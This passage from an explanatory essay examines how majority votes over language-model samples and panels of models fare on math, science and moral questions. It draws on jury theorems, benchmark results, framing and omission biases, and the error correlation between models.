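Dietrich and Spiekermann respond by weakening the competence condition rather than giving up on jury theorems. Their result, which the Encyclopedia calls the competence-sensitive jury theorem, has two premises:

1. Given the problem, the voters are right or wrong independently of one another.
2. Competence on the problem is the same for all voters, and it tends to exceed one half. This "tendency to competence" means that, for any amount ε, a competence of 1/2 + ε is at least as common among the problems as a competence of 1/2 − ε.

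The second premise allows voters to be incompetent on many problems. It requires only that problems with competence 0.6 are at least as common as problems with competence 0.4, that problems with competence 0.9 are at least as common as problems with competence 0.1, and so on for every such pair. If both premises hold, adding voters never makes the majority less accurate on average, and its accuracy converges to

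Pr(p > 1/2) + ½ Pr(p = 1/2),

the probability that the problem is one on which voters are competent, plus half the probability that they are no better or worse than a coin. If advisers face easy problems 80 percent of the time and difficult ones 20 percent of the time, the majority's accuracy approaches 0.8. It approaches 1 only if voters are competent on practically every problem.

Samples from one model satisfy the first premise, and they all have the same competence on any given question. Whether a model tends to competence depends on the questions. It plausibly does on a broad mixture of moral questions, most of them easy. This is much less plausible for questions selected because people find them hard or because models are known to do badly on them.

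Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that their theorem restores the importance of education, which can seem unnecessary if large crowds are infallible. Similarly, drawing more samples from a model can't raise the limit. Only changing the model or the question can do that, by raising competence from below one half to above it.

### A vote that gets better and then worse

Without the tendency to competence, a vote can improve at first and then deteriorate. The model with competence 0.9 on half the questions and 0.4 on the other half, with two options each, is an example:

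| Votes | Accuracy where competence is 0.9 | Accuracy where competence is 0.4 | Accuracy over all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 40.0% | 65.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 35.2% | 66.2% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 31.7% | 65.4% |
| 7 | 99.7% | 29.0% | 64.4% |
| 25 | 100.0% | 15.4% | 57.7% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Someone who compared one vote with three would conclude that voting helps, but with 25 votes they would find that it lowered accuracy by more than 7 percentage points compared with a single vote.

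An identity in Liu (2026), *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, explains the reversal. It gives the effect of two extra votes, which matter only when the existing margin is a single vote. Let n be the existing odd number of votes and k = (n + 1)/2, the number needed for a majority. The probabilities that the extra votes rescue the correct answer and that they defeat it are, in that order,

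C(n, k) × [p(1 − p)]ᵏ × p and C(n, k) × [p(1 − p)]ᵏ × (1 − p),

so the two extra votes change the probability of a correct majority by the difference between them,

C(n, k) × [p(1 − p)]ᵏ × (2p − 1).

The last factor, 2p − 1, makes the change positive when p is above one half and negative when p is below it. The factor p(1 − p) determines how quickly the changes shrink as votes are added. It is largest when p is close to one half, so extra votes still have an effect on questions where the model is nearly undecided long after their effect on other questions has become negligible.

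In the example, going from one vote to three raises accuracy by 0.072 on the easier questions and lowers it by 0.048 on the harder ones, so the average rises by 0.012. Going from three votes to five adds only 0.019 on the easier questions, where the vote is already nearly always right, and subtracts 0.035 on the harder ones, so the average falls by about 0.008. Every later pair of votes also lowers the average, because each extra pair multiplies the ratio of gain to loss by 0.375. This factor is the value of p(1 − p) on the easier questions, 0.09, divided by its value on the harder ones, 0.24.

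The example violates the second premise of the competence-sensitive theorem. Half the questions have competence 0.4, and none has competence 0.6, which is equally far above one half. The questions with competence 0.9 don't make up for this, because the premise compares them with questions of competence 0.1.

Suppose instead that competence is 0.4 on 30 percent of the questions, 0.6 on another 30 percent, and 0.9 on the remaining 40 percent. The gains on the questions at 0.6 then exactly cancel the losses on those at 0.4, whatever the number of votes. Overall accuracy rises from 66.0 percent with one vote to 68.9 percent with three and 69.7 percent with five, and approaches 70 percent as more votes are added. Liu proves that when the premise holds, each extra pair of votes also adds no more than the pair before it, so most of the benefit comes early.

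Average competence alone doesn't reveal which way a vote will go. Liu constructs five sets of questions on which a single sample is right 75 percent of the time:

- In one, the model always gives the same answer to any given question, so voting changes nothing.
- In another, accuracy drops quickly toward 67 percent.
- A third set has accuracy rising until there are five votes and then falling toward 70 percent.
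- The opposite happens in a fourth, where accuracy dips until there are five votes and eventually climbs to about 79 percent.
- In the last, accuracy creeps up so slowly that the early votes show almost no gain, although its limit is 100 percent.

Evaluators can't safely extrapolate the limit from a few measurements. Liu proves that accuracy measured at any fixed set of jury sizes doesn't determine the limit without further assumptions about the questions. With 25 votes, a model whose competence is 0.51 on every question is right about 54 percent of the time, and one whose competence is 0.49 is right about 46 percent of the time. An evaluator with a hundred labelled questions could easily confuse the two, even though the first model's accuracy approaches 100 percent as votes are added and the second's approaches 0 percent.

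In *Extending Test-Time Scaling*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro three problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and took votes over as many as 30 solutions. Average accuracy rose at first, then fell once the vote included more than 15 solutions. The cause is clear from the answers. Larger votes did better on two of the problems but steadily worse on the third, where the model gave the incorrect answer "2" more often than the correct answer "4". Three problems with five trials each are too few to show how common this pattern is.

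### How often the modal answer is wrong

The available measurements of how often a model's most common answer is wrong come from mathematics and science, where answer keys exist. A vote over many samples converges to the most common answer on moral questions too, because the limit depends only on how often the model gives each answer. The error rate may differ, however. Writers of difficult science tests choose wrong options that look plausible, which probably makes it unusually common for the most common answer to be wrong. But on moral questions with two options, all errors fall on the same answer, so the correct answer needs more than half the votes to win.

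Bay and Yearick's records and those of *When Self-Consistency Backfires* allow a comparison of single samples with large votes. The comparison covers the grade-school problems of GSM8K, the 500 competition problems of MATH-500, and the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, which have four options each.

| Model and questions | Samples per question | One sample right | Vote right | Source |
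|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | up to 10,000 | 93% | 97% | Bay and Yearick |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | up to 10,000 | 77% | 87% | Bay and Yearick |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH-500 | 256 | 27% | 45% | Bay and Yearick |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA Diamond | 64 | 34% | 37% | *When Self-Consistency Backfires* |
| Llama-3-8B, GPQA Diamond | 64 | 27% | 31% | *When Self-Consistency Backfires* |

Voting raised average accuracy in every row, so these models have some tendency to competence on these questions. But accuracy stayed below 100 percent in every row, and far below it where the questions were hard for the model. On MATH-500, the vote had almost stopped improving by about 64 samples. The correct answer appeared at least once among the 256 samples on 88 percent of the problems, but on nearly half of those a wrong answer appeared more often, so the vote missed the correct one.

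Li and Long found wrong majorities in much smaller votes. They took nine samples per MATH-500 problem from OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini and from Qwen2.5-7B. A wrong answer won the vote on 28.4 percent of problems for gpt-4.1-mini and 27.2 percent for Qwen. For each model, the correct answer appeared at least once but lost on 6.6 percent of all problems. On the other problems where a wrong answer won, the correct answer never appeared, so no way of counting the nine votes could have recovered it. Li and Long limited each sample to 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off some long solutions and made both models look weaker than they are.

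In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Utkarsh Bahuguna compared the expected accuracy of one sample with that of a 64-sample vote on each of the 198 science questions. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6 percent of the questions for Qwen and 65.7 percent for Llama, even though average accuracy rose slightly for both. Bahuguna formed the hypothesis on 47 of the questions and registered it before analysing the other 151, where the rates were similar. The Llama result is less surprising than the Qwen one, because a single Llama sample was right only slightly more often than a random guess among four options.

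The average can rise while most questions get worse because, with four options, the largest possible gain is bigger than the largest possible loss. Voting can lower accuracy on a question by at most 50 points, because a correct answer that isn't the model's most common one has a probability below 50 percent. It can raise accuracy by nearly 75 points, because the most common of four answers can have a probability just above 25 percent. Bahuguna's largest losses were 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, and the largest gains were 66 and 70. With two options, gains and losses are both limited to 50 points, so voting on a two-option moral question doesn't have this advantage.

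Lopsided votes were not reliably correct either. When at least three quarters of Qwen's samples agreed on one of these science questions, their answer was correct 52.5 percent of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6 percent, slightly lower than when fewer than half of its samples agreed. The odds formula gives odds of more than 400,000 to 1 in favour of the majority's answer for a 48 to 16 split on a two-option question with competence 0.6. It fails here because it assumes a fixed competence, and on some of these questions the model strongly favours a wrong answer.

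Bahuguna also examined the samples that disagreed with their question's most common answer. Even in these, when Qwen wrote the letter of its chosen option, it typically gave that letter odds of more than 700 million to 1 over the next most likely option. The written reasoning had apparently already determined the answer. If so, the random variation that voting averages out lies mainly in which line of argument a sample follows, rather than in the final choice between answers.

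These are mostly small models, and the GSM8K results show that a larger one can have far fewer wrong modal answers. But stronger models still repeat some mistakes. Bahuguna cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. Sixty percent of their errors were on questions where at least 80 percent of the answers agreed across rewordings with the same meaning. Wrong modal answers, which more votes can't correct, may therefore occur on a small share of questions but account for a large share of the remaining errors.

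### Reasoning makes errors rarer and more uniform

Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, which could affect how often a model's most common answer is wrong and how strongly the model favours it. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured both effects in two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters. A setting turns their reasoning on or off without changing their parameters, so differences in training can't explain the results. Each model answered 1,171 questions from five benchmarks eight times in each mode, as part of a larger study with 74,944 samples.

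With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match, for both models on all five benchmarks. For the smaller model on MATH-500, the probability of a match rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Several of the ten differences could individually be due to chance, so the evidence is their consistent direction. The effect also appeared in all nine usable comparisons restricted to questions that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes, so it did not come merely from comparing different questions.

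Reasoning also cut the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were correct, from 36.9 percent to 13.6 percent on average. The two effects roughly cancelled out in the overall benefit from voting. On MATH-500, across all the models in the study, an eight-sample vote removed about a quarter of the errors that single samples made, with or without reasoning.

For a moral question with two options, reasoning matters only if it moves the model's competence across one half. It can't make the errors more uniform, because all wrong verdicts are already the same. Althoubi could count how often fewer than half the samples were right because the benchmarks came with answer keys. If turning on reasoning changed a model's modal verdict on the nurse's lie from "permissible" to "wrong", an investigator would need an independent view of the lie to know whether the reasoning had corrected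 a mistake or introduced one.

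## Which errors in a model's moral verdicts survive repeated sampling?

A vote over many samples returns the model's most common answer. It therefore removes random errors, which vary from one sample to the next, but not systematic errors, which recur in most samples. How much voting can improve moral verdicts depends on how much of a model's error is random, and for many recent models very little of it seems to be.

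One large study, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* by van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), used 2,939 disputes that people had posted to Reddit's "Am I the Asshole?" forum, where strangers judge who behaved badly. Four models had to put the fault on the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. To measure how much each model's verdicts varied, the researchers took 15 samples on each of 200 disputes and computed the normalized entropy,

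NE = −(1 / log 5) × Σ pₖ log pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of samples that gave verdict k. The result is 0 if all the samples agree and 1 if the five verdicts are equally common. A 14 to 1 split gives 0.15, and a 10 to 5 split gives 0.40.

The averages were 0.043 for GPT-4.1, 0.055 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.093 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.157 for DeepSeek V3. The smallest possible disagreement scores 0.15, so GPT-4.1 must have given the same verdict all 15 times on more than 70 percent of the disputes. These samples used a fairly low temperature of 0.4, which reduces variation. But Huang (2026) still found little variation in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, which used a temperature of 1 and contested life-and-death dilemmas. Excluding models that often refused or answered at the extremes, 82 to 92 percent of the combinations of dilemma and question form produced the same verdict on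 every repeat.

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five newer models 100 scenarios, three times with extended reasoning and three times without. The three verdicts differed on zero to seven scenarios, depending on the model and mode. Turning on reasoning changed the majority verdict on 1 percent of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6 percent for GPT-5.5, 8 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9 percent for Qwen3.5. Claude may have been stable only because it hardly reasoned, since it averaged 33 reasoning tokens per answer and Qwen averaged 2,639.

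A split of 16 to 9 on the nurse's lie would therefore be unusual for most of these models. On most questions, a vote would give the same verdict as a single sample.

### The same dispute, told differently

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, write nearly 30,000 altered versions of the disputes. Some versions had small surface edits, such as a deleted sentence or different weather. Others retold the story from a new point of view or added a persuasive remark, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered texts and judged that all preserved the core conflict. In separate tests, the researchers changed only the instructions. They either asked for the explanation before the verdict or moved the same instructions into the system message, a separate field for standing instructions.

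The table shows how often each change altered the verdict. For comparison, the second column shows how often three runs on the unaltered dispute did not all agree.

| Model | Unaltered runs disagreed | Surface edit | Persuasive remark | New point of view | Explanation first | Instructions moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 21% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% | 13% | 11% |
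| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% | 30% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% | 27% | 19% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the effect of surface edits as mostly sampling noise, because the edits changed 7.5 percent of verdicts on average, close to the rate at which unaltered runs disagreed. This probably overstates the role of noise, since three unaltered runs have more chances to disagree with one another than one altered run has to depart from the usual verdict. For GPT-4.1, surface edits changed verdicts more often than the unaltered runs disagreed.

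Changes in point of view had a much larger effect, moving verdicts away from blaming one person and toward blaming everyone or no one. Retelling the story in the third person changed 27.3 percent of verdicts. Another version, which kept the first person but removed the forum's vocabulary and ended with "Am I at fault?", changed 21.3 percent. The second result suggests that much of the effect comes from taking the story out of the forum, which has its own customs about blame, rather than from changing the narrator.

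GPT-4.1 repeated its verdicts more reliably than any of the other models, but it changed 39 percent of them when the researchers moved its instructions. The last two columns are based on only 100 unaltered texts, chosen so that each type of verdict was equally common. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and those were the hardest to change, so the instructions would probably have a smaller effect on an ordinary mixture of disputes.

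Most of the changes occurred in disputes with no clear culprit. Altering the text changed 54.0 percent of verdicts that no one was at fault, but only 8.9 percent of those that blamed the other party. In one dispute, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea with caffeine, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models at first blamed nobody. When "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced his closing question, three models blamed him.

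Disagreement among samples gives some warning of this fragility. The researchers measured entropy across 14 of the 15 runs, then checked whether an alteration changed the verdict from the remaining run. The correlation between entropy and how often verdicts changed ranged from 0.23 to 0.49, depending on the model. At an entropy of 0.4, the predicted chance that an alteration changes the verdict was between 35 and 55 percent. At 0.05, where the samples nearly always agree, it was still between 15 and 25 percent, so near-unanimous agreement is only a weak reason to trust a verdict.

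Some rewordings leave models' verdicts unchanged. Madur wrote ten pairs of scenarios with the same meaning, and every model gave matching verdicts on at least nine of them. Ten pairs are too few to rule out a moderate rate of change, and many of the scenarios were variations on famous cases. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* reports far larger effects for models acting as agents, such as one that detects a leak at a chemical plant and must decide whether to intervene without a manager's approval. The researchers took 100 samples under each of five paraphrases. In the most extreme case, paraphrasing alone changed how often a model took the action by 99 percentage points, so a hundred samples would have been almost unanimous under either paraphrase, but for opposite decisions.

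### A pull toward "no" and a pull toward doing nothing

Psychologists have identified two systematic errors that can affect answers to almost any moral question. A model with yes–no bias tends to answer "no" whatever "no" means. It might answer "no" when asked whether the nurse's lie was wrong and, in a separate conversation, "no" when asked whether it was permissible. A model with omission bias tends to favour doing nothing, whatever the outcome.

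Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested for both biases in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. They gave 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. A second study, with 474 new participants, used logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas, and a third used everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit. The models showed both biases throughout.

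For the everyday conflicts, 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports an average gap between "yes" and "no" of 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for the models. Inaction had an even larger effect. In questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 percent of the time when it didn't.

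As Dolan (2025) explains in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the last study traced the biases to a stage of training by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained to be a chatbot showed both biases strongly. Neither the original pretrained version nor one trained further on data from psychology experiments did. This is evidence about only one model family, but it shows why taking more samples can't remove the biases, since every sample has whatever biases the training introduced.

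Yes–no bias has several possible causes, which Huang set out to separate. In an ordinary yes-or-no question, the word "no", its position as the last option and the verdict it expresses all coincide. Huang put 20 dilemmas, 19 of them taken verbatim from Cheung and colleagues, to models in versions that combined three changes:

1. reversing the question, from "do you approve?" to "do you oppose?";
2. reversing the order in which the answers appear;
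3. replacing "yes" and "no" with labels such as A and B, and swapping which label stands for which answer.

A model biased towards the word "no" should lose that bias when the answer options no longer include the word. A model biased towards the last option should change its answer when the order of the options changes. Only a tendency to reject whatever the question proposes should persist through both changes.

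The first version of the study, in July 2026, found that nearly all of the bias came from the answer's wording and position. Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning had the strongest biases, −0.52 toward the word "no" and −0.39 toward the last option, on a scale where 0 means no pull and −1 means a complete pull. GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models had almost none. When the options were labeled A and B, the pull toward the verdict itself was close to zero. When the models chose between two courses of action, without "yes" or "no", every model's bias was below 0.1 in size. On this evidence, models that kept answering "no" were not especially inclined to reject things.

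A November 2026 revision, covering ten models and 1.35 million trials, qualified this conclusion. Huang found that several of the newest models had almost no gap between a question and its reverse, but had a bias of up to +0.42 toward one verdict regardless of its label. A positive value means that the model tends to affirm the question. Presumably the different biases had cancelled out in the ordinary format. An evaluator who looked only at the yes–no gap would have judged these models unbiased.

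Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built a larger test for omission bias, with 218 paired scenarios, in *OMIT the Action*. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road. In the first version, a friend who can kill it humanely is waiting for the driver's word, and the question is whether the driver should tell him to do it. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether the driver should stop him. Answering "no" both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and die quickly in the second. The paper counts this as omission bias, and "yes" both times as action bias.

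The rate of omission bias ranged from 6.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55.0 percent for Gemma 3 12B, and in each of three model families the larger model had the lower rate. Llama 3.1's rate was 49.1 percent with 8 billion parameters and 11.0 percent with 70 billion. But Gemini also answered "yes" to both versions in 22.7 percent of pairs, so its low rate of omission bias doesn't mean that the framing didn't affect it. Lee and colleagues had selected scenarios on which simulated adherents of different moral theories disagreed. The average rate across models was about 30 percent on these and about 17 percent on scenarios drawn at random from the whole pool.

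Huang's work reveals a weakness in the test. Doing nothing always corresponds to the answer "no", so a model that simply answered "no" every time would get the highest possible score for omission bias. Asking "Will you let your friend go ahead?" in the second version would distinguish omission bias from a bias toward "no", because "yes" would then mean doing nothing.

Omission bias became less common, on average, when the prompt had the models reason step by step before answering or first state the relevant moral principle. It became more common when the prompt had them give a tentative answer and then argue against it, or imagine the opposite version of the scenario. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that commits to inaction early may use its later reasoning to justify that answer. The prompts that reduced omission bias also produced more "yes" answers to both versions, so part of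 the improvement came from replacing omission bias with a tendency to answer "yes".

### Is favouring omissions a mistake?

Many people believe it is worse to do harm than to allow it. On that view, the two versions of the deer case differ morally, because the driver causes the death in one and merely doesn't prevent it in the other. Someone could reasonably refuse to order the killing and also refuse to interfere with a friend who had decided on it, and both "no" answers would follow from a single principle. Lee and colleagues say their measure doesn't imply that action or inaction is morally superior. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* likewise counts consistent deferral to the status quo as a coherent policy, and allows that declining to act can be a valid response to moral uncertainty.

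*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* objects more broadly that anyone who removes biases from a model has to make an ethical decision about which ones to keep. It suggests judging a bias by how well it works in practice. That is reasonable where results can be measured, but it doesn't settle whether allowing a death is less bad than causing one.

The objection is right that a preference for omissions isn't always an error, but it doesn't justify everything the experiments found. Lee and colleagues describe a model that advises letting a scheduled operation go ahead, but advises against arranging the same operation for the same patient if it isn't scheduled. Few defenders of the distinction between doing and allowing would think the advice should depend on whether the operation was already scheduled. The difference in the altruism problems, between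 about half when helping takes action and 99.25 percent when it takes none, is also hard to justify. If helping is optional when it takes action, it is odd for it to become practically mandatory when it takes none and the helper's sacrifice is similar.

Yes–no bias can't be defended in a similar way. If "permissible" means "not wrong", the nurse's lie must be either permissible or wrong, and no moral theory makes the answer depend on which word appears last.

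### Balancing the question before the vote

Suppose that the nurse's lie was wrong, and that a model leans slightly toward that verdict. The model answers "wrong" with probability 0.75 when told that the nurse "lied to" the patient, and with probability 0.35 when told that she "comforted" him with news of his son. The table shows how often a majority vote returns "wrong" if a coin flip settles ties.

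| Samples | All with "comforted" | Half with each wording |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 63% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 86% |
| 1,000 | practically never | more than 99.9% |

A hundred samples with "comforted" are like a hundred jurors who have all heard the same slanted summary of the evidence. Even if they deliberate separately and vote honestly, they can't correct for what the summary left out. If half the jurors instead hear a summary slanted the other way, the slants largely cancel, and the jurors' small lean toward the correct verdict can decide the vote.

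Huang's model of framing shows when this works. It gives the probability that a model supports an act under two opposite presentations as

p₊ = σ((θ + m) / s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m) / s), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θ is the model's underlying stance on the act, from −1 to 1, and m is the pull of the presentation. The smaller s is, the more sharply the model's answers change with its stance. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 without extended reasoning, Huang estimated a pull of −0.13 from the order of the answers and values of s around 0.16. If the model's stance on some act is slightly favourable, at 0.05, it supports the act with probability 0.38 in one order and 0.75 in the other. A large vote using only the first order would go against the act. A large vote split equally between the two orders would support it, because the average probability is 0.57.

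This doesn't depend on the particular numbers. The two probabilities average more than one half exactly when (θ + m) + (θ − m) is positive. The pull m cancels, however strong it is, so the condition is just that θ is positive. A balanced vote therefore converges to the side the model's stance favours, but a vote under one presentation converges to the other side whenever the pull opposes the stance and is stronger.

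The average of a few samples spread over several equivalent forms of a question can therefore vary less than the average of many samples under one form. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Huang found that the variance between equivalent forms, including different orders, was about 25 times the variance between repeats of the same form. If the variance between repeats is 1, the average of 100 samples under one randomly chosen form has a variance of 25 + 1/100, or about 25, while the average of two samples, each under a different randomly chosen form, has a variance of 25/2 + 1/2 = 13. Depending on the model, between 15 and 50 percent of the dilemmas had at least two equivalent forms with opposite majority verdicts.

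Some researchers already balance their questions. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) calls presenting both orders standard practice, and notes that order and wording also affect people's moral judgments. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, asked about each scenario in three question forms and two orders, ten times each, and averaged the 60 answers. Huang's November results imply that researchers also need to reverse the question itself in half the samples, because changing labels and order doesn't correct a tendency to affirm whatever the question proposes. They then have to translate the reversed answers back before counting.

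### What balancing leaves in place

Balancing is simplest for the order of two answers, since there are only two orders and they bias the verdict in opposite directions. Descriptions of an act don't naturally come in such pairs. If the second wording in the nurse example had raised the probability of "wrong" only to 0.60, the average would have been 0.475 and a large balanced vote would have returned "permissible". The evaluator's choice of wordings can thus influence the result, even when each wording is sampled equally often.

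The evaluator must also decide which differences are morally irrelevant. A model that answers "no" to both versions of the deer case gives one vote for killing the deer and one against, so a vote that samples both versions equally ends in a tie. The tie is sensible if the model merely prefers inaction. But if the distinction between doing and allowing matters morally, the versions are different questions, and averaging them discards the distinction that each answer should depend on.

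Sauter and Schirmer changed features that many people consider relevant, such as replacing strangers with the decision-maker's family. With form and order balanced, most of these changes made the 22 models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break a moral rule. In a survey of 132 people, the same kinds of change shifted answers by an average of 8 to 12 points. Combining answers to such versions in one vote would cancel the models' sensitivity to circumstances along with any bias.

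Polling a model in several languages may also fail to cancel its errors. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open-weight models in six languages, partly on dilemmas labelled by native speakers of each language. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' agreement with those labels was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The errors are not equal and opposite across languages, so giving each language the same number of votes could make an English verdict less reliable. If correct verdicts depend on a community's norms, the right answer may also differ between languages.

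Even perfect balance would remove only errors that change with the presentation. *Consistency Is Not Validity* reports that training a model on its own moral arguments cut the share of verdicts that changed when the options were reversed, from 14.3 to 6.6 percent. But the model still sided with the narrator in 44.0 percent of cases, compared with 45.3 percent before. Telling the story from the other party's side can expose that tendency, but reversing the options can't, because the narrator stays the same.

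Such reversals cannot cancel out a moral view that a model holds however the question is presented. After balancing form and order, Sauter and Schirmer found that 19 of their 22 models usually preferred to follow the moral rule, even in dilemmas designed to make breaking it attractive. One scenario asks whether to kill a gang leader if that is the only way to save the gang's hostages. If the right answer is to kill him but a model refuses under every phrasing, balanced sampling will return the refusal every time.

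## How independent are the errors of different models?

If one model refuses to endorse killing the gang leader however the question is phrased, a panel of different models can still outvote it, provided the other models don't share its view. This is a reason to use such a panel, but it applies only to the extent that the models' errors differ. If every developer's model refuses for similar reasons, the panel's majority vote will be a refusal as reliably as a majority of repeated samples from one model would be.

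Researchers need an answer key to measure how much models' errors differ, so most of the evidence comes from factual tasks such as reading comprehension, law, medicine and forecasting. On these tasks, models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

### Error correlation and the effective number of votes

Error correlation, written r, is a measure of how far two voters tend to be wrong on the same questions. It is 0 if they are wrong together only as often as chance would produce, and 1 if they are always wrong together. If each voter is wrong with probability e, then

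r = (P(both wrong) − e²) / (e(1 − e)).

If two models each get 30 percent of questions wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 9 percent of the questions. If both are wrong on 17.2 percent, the correlation between their errors (r) is 0.39.

The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes that would carry the same information as the correlated votes actually cast. For k voters with average correlation r, the usual formula, which comes from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling, is

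k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Nine judges with r = 0.391 have 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Adding judges can never raise this above 1/r, which is 2.56 here, because the denominator grows almost in proportion to the number of judges. A hundred such judges would have 2.52 effective votes. Lowering the correlation helps far more than adding judges. Nine judges with r = 0.2 would have about 3.5 effective votes.

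The formula is exact for the variance of the share of voters who are wrong, if they all have the same error rate e. With k independent voters, this variance is e(1 − e)/k. Correlation multiplies it by 1 + (k − 1)r, because the errors cancel less. The share of wrong votes among the nine judges therefore varies from question to question as much as it would among 2.18 independent voters.

For the accuracy of a majority vote, the formula is only an approximation. The majority is wrong when more than half the voters are wrong, and r doesn't determine how often that happens. Consider two very large panels whose members err independently once the question is fixed:

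| | Competence of each member | Average competence | r | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 0.95 on half the questions, 0.45 on the rest | 0.70 | 0.30 | about 50% |
| Panel B | 0.825 on 80% of questions, 0.20 on the rest | 0.70 | 0.30 | about 80% |

The formula gives both panels at most 3.4 effective votes, but panel B does much better because its shared errors are concentrated on a few questions, where nearly all its members are wrong. In panel A, a slim majority is wrong on half of all questions.

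### How accurate can an endless panel become?

To predict accuracy, one needs an assumption about how errors cluster. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, assume a single shared factor. On each question, every model has a hidden score

√ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × ξ,

and it answers wrongly if the score falls below a threshold. All the models share U, which is low when the question is misleading, while each has its own ξ. Both are random numbers from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The latent correlation ρ sets how much of the score is shared, and the threshold is set so that each model is right with probability a.

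On any one question U is fixed, so the models err independently. An endless panel is then right whenever U is high enough to give each member a better than even chance of being right. The probability of that is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) / √ρ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. This is the limit from Dietrich and Spiekermann's competence-sensitive theorem, the share of questions on which voters are competent, with a particular assumption about how competence varies.

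For a = 0.70 and ρ = 0.5, Φ⁻¹(a) is 0.524. Dividing by √0.5 gives 0.742, and Φ(0.742) is 0.77. As the number of models grows, the accuracy of their majority vote therefore approaches a limit only 7 percentage points above the accuracy of one model. If ρ were 0.1, the limit would be 0.95, and if it were 0.9, the limit would be 0.71. Turkmen and colleagues prove that under this statistical model no other way of combining the votes has a higher limit.

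The latent correlation ρ is the correlation between the models' hidden scores, which differs from r, the correlation between their errors. At 70 percent accuracy, ρ = 0.5 corresponds to an r of about 0.32.

Turkmen and colleagues fitted a version of the model that allows a separate correlation for each pair, using 12 language models' answers to medical exam questions converted to true-or-false form. The average latent correlation was 0.55. The fitted model also reproduced how often many language models were wrong together, which the pairwise correlations alone don't guarantee. The average correlation was 0.90 when language models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. If a single shared factor produced a correlation of 0.90, a majority vote of infinitely many models, each 94 percent accurate, would be right only about 95 percent of the time.

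### When correlation does no lasting harm

Correlated voters can sometimes avoid such a ceiling. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves that, under mild further conditions, a suitable voting rule still converges to the correct answer if the average covariance between voters shrinks toward zero as the group grows. For two voters with the same error rate e, whose errors have correlation r, the covariance is r × e(1 − e).

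Suppose each citizen's errors have a correlation of 0.4 with those of ten acquaintances and are uncorrelated with everyone else's. Among k citizens, the average correlation is 4/(k − 1), so the effective number of votes is k/5. A thousand citizens then have 200 effective votes, and a million have 200,000. Adding citizens still helps, though less than it would if their errors were independent. Pivato shows that social networks can meet the condition as long as they aren't too richly connected.

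The average correlation between language models' errors probably doesn't shrink as a panel grows, because a new model trained on much the same text as the others is likely to be correlated with all of them, not just a few. Such a panel more closely resembles the voters in a result by Dietrich and List that Pivato describes. If all voters rely on the same few fallible sources, even a huge electorate can't be more reliable than those sources.

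### Nine judges with about two votes

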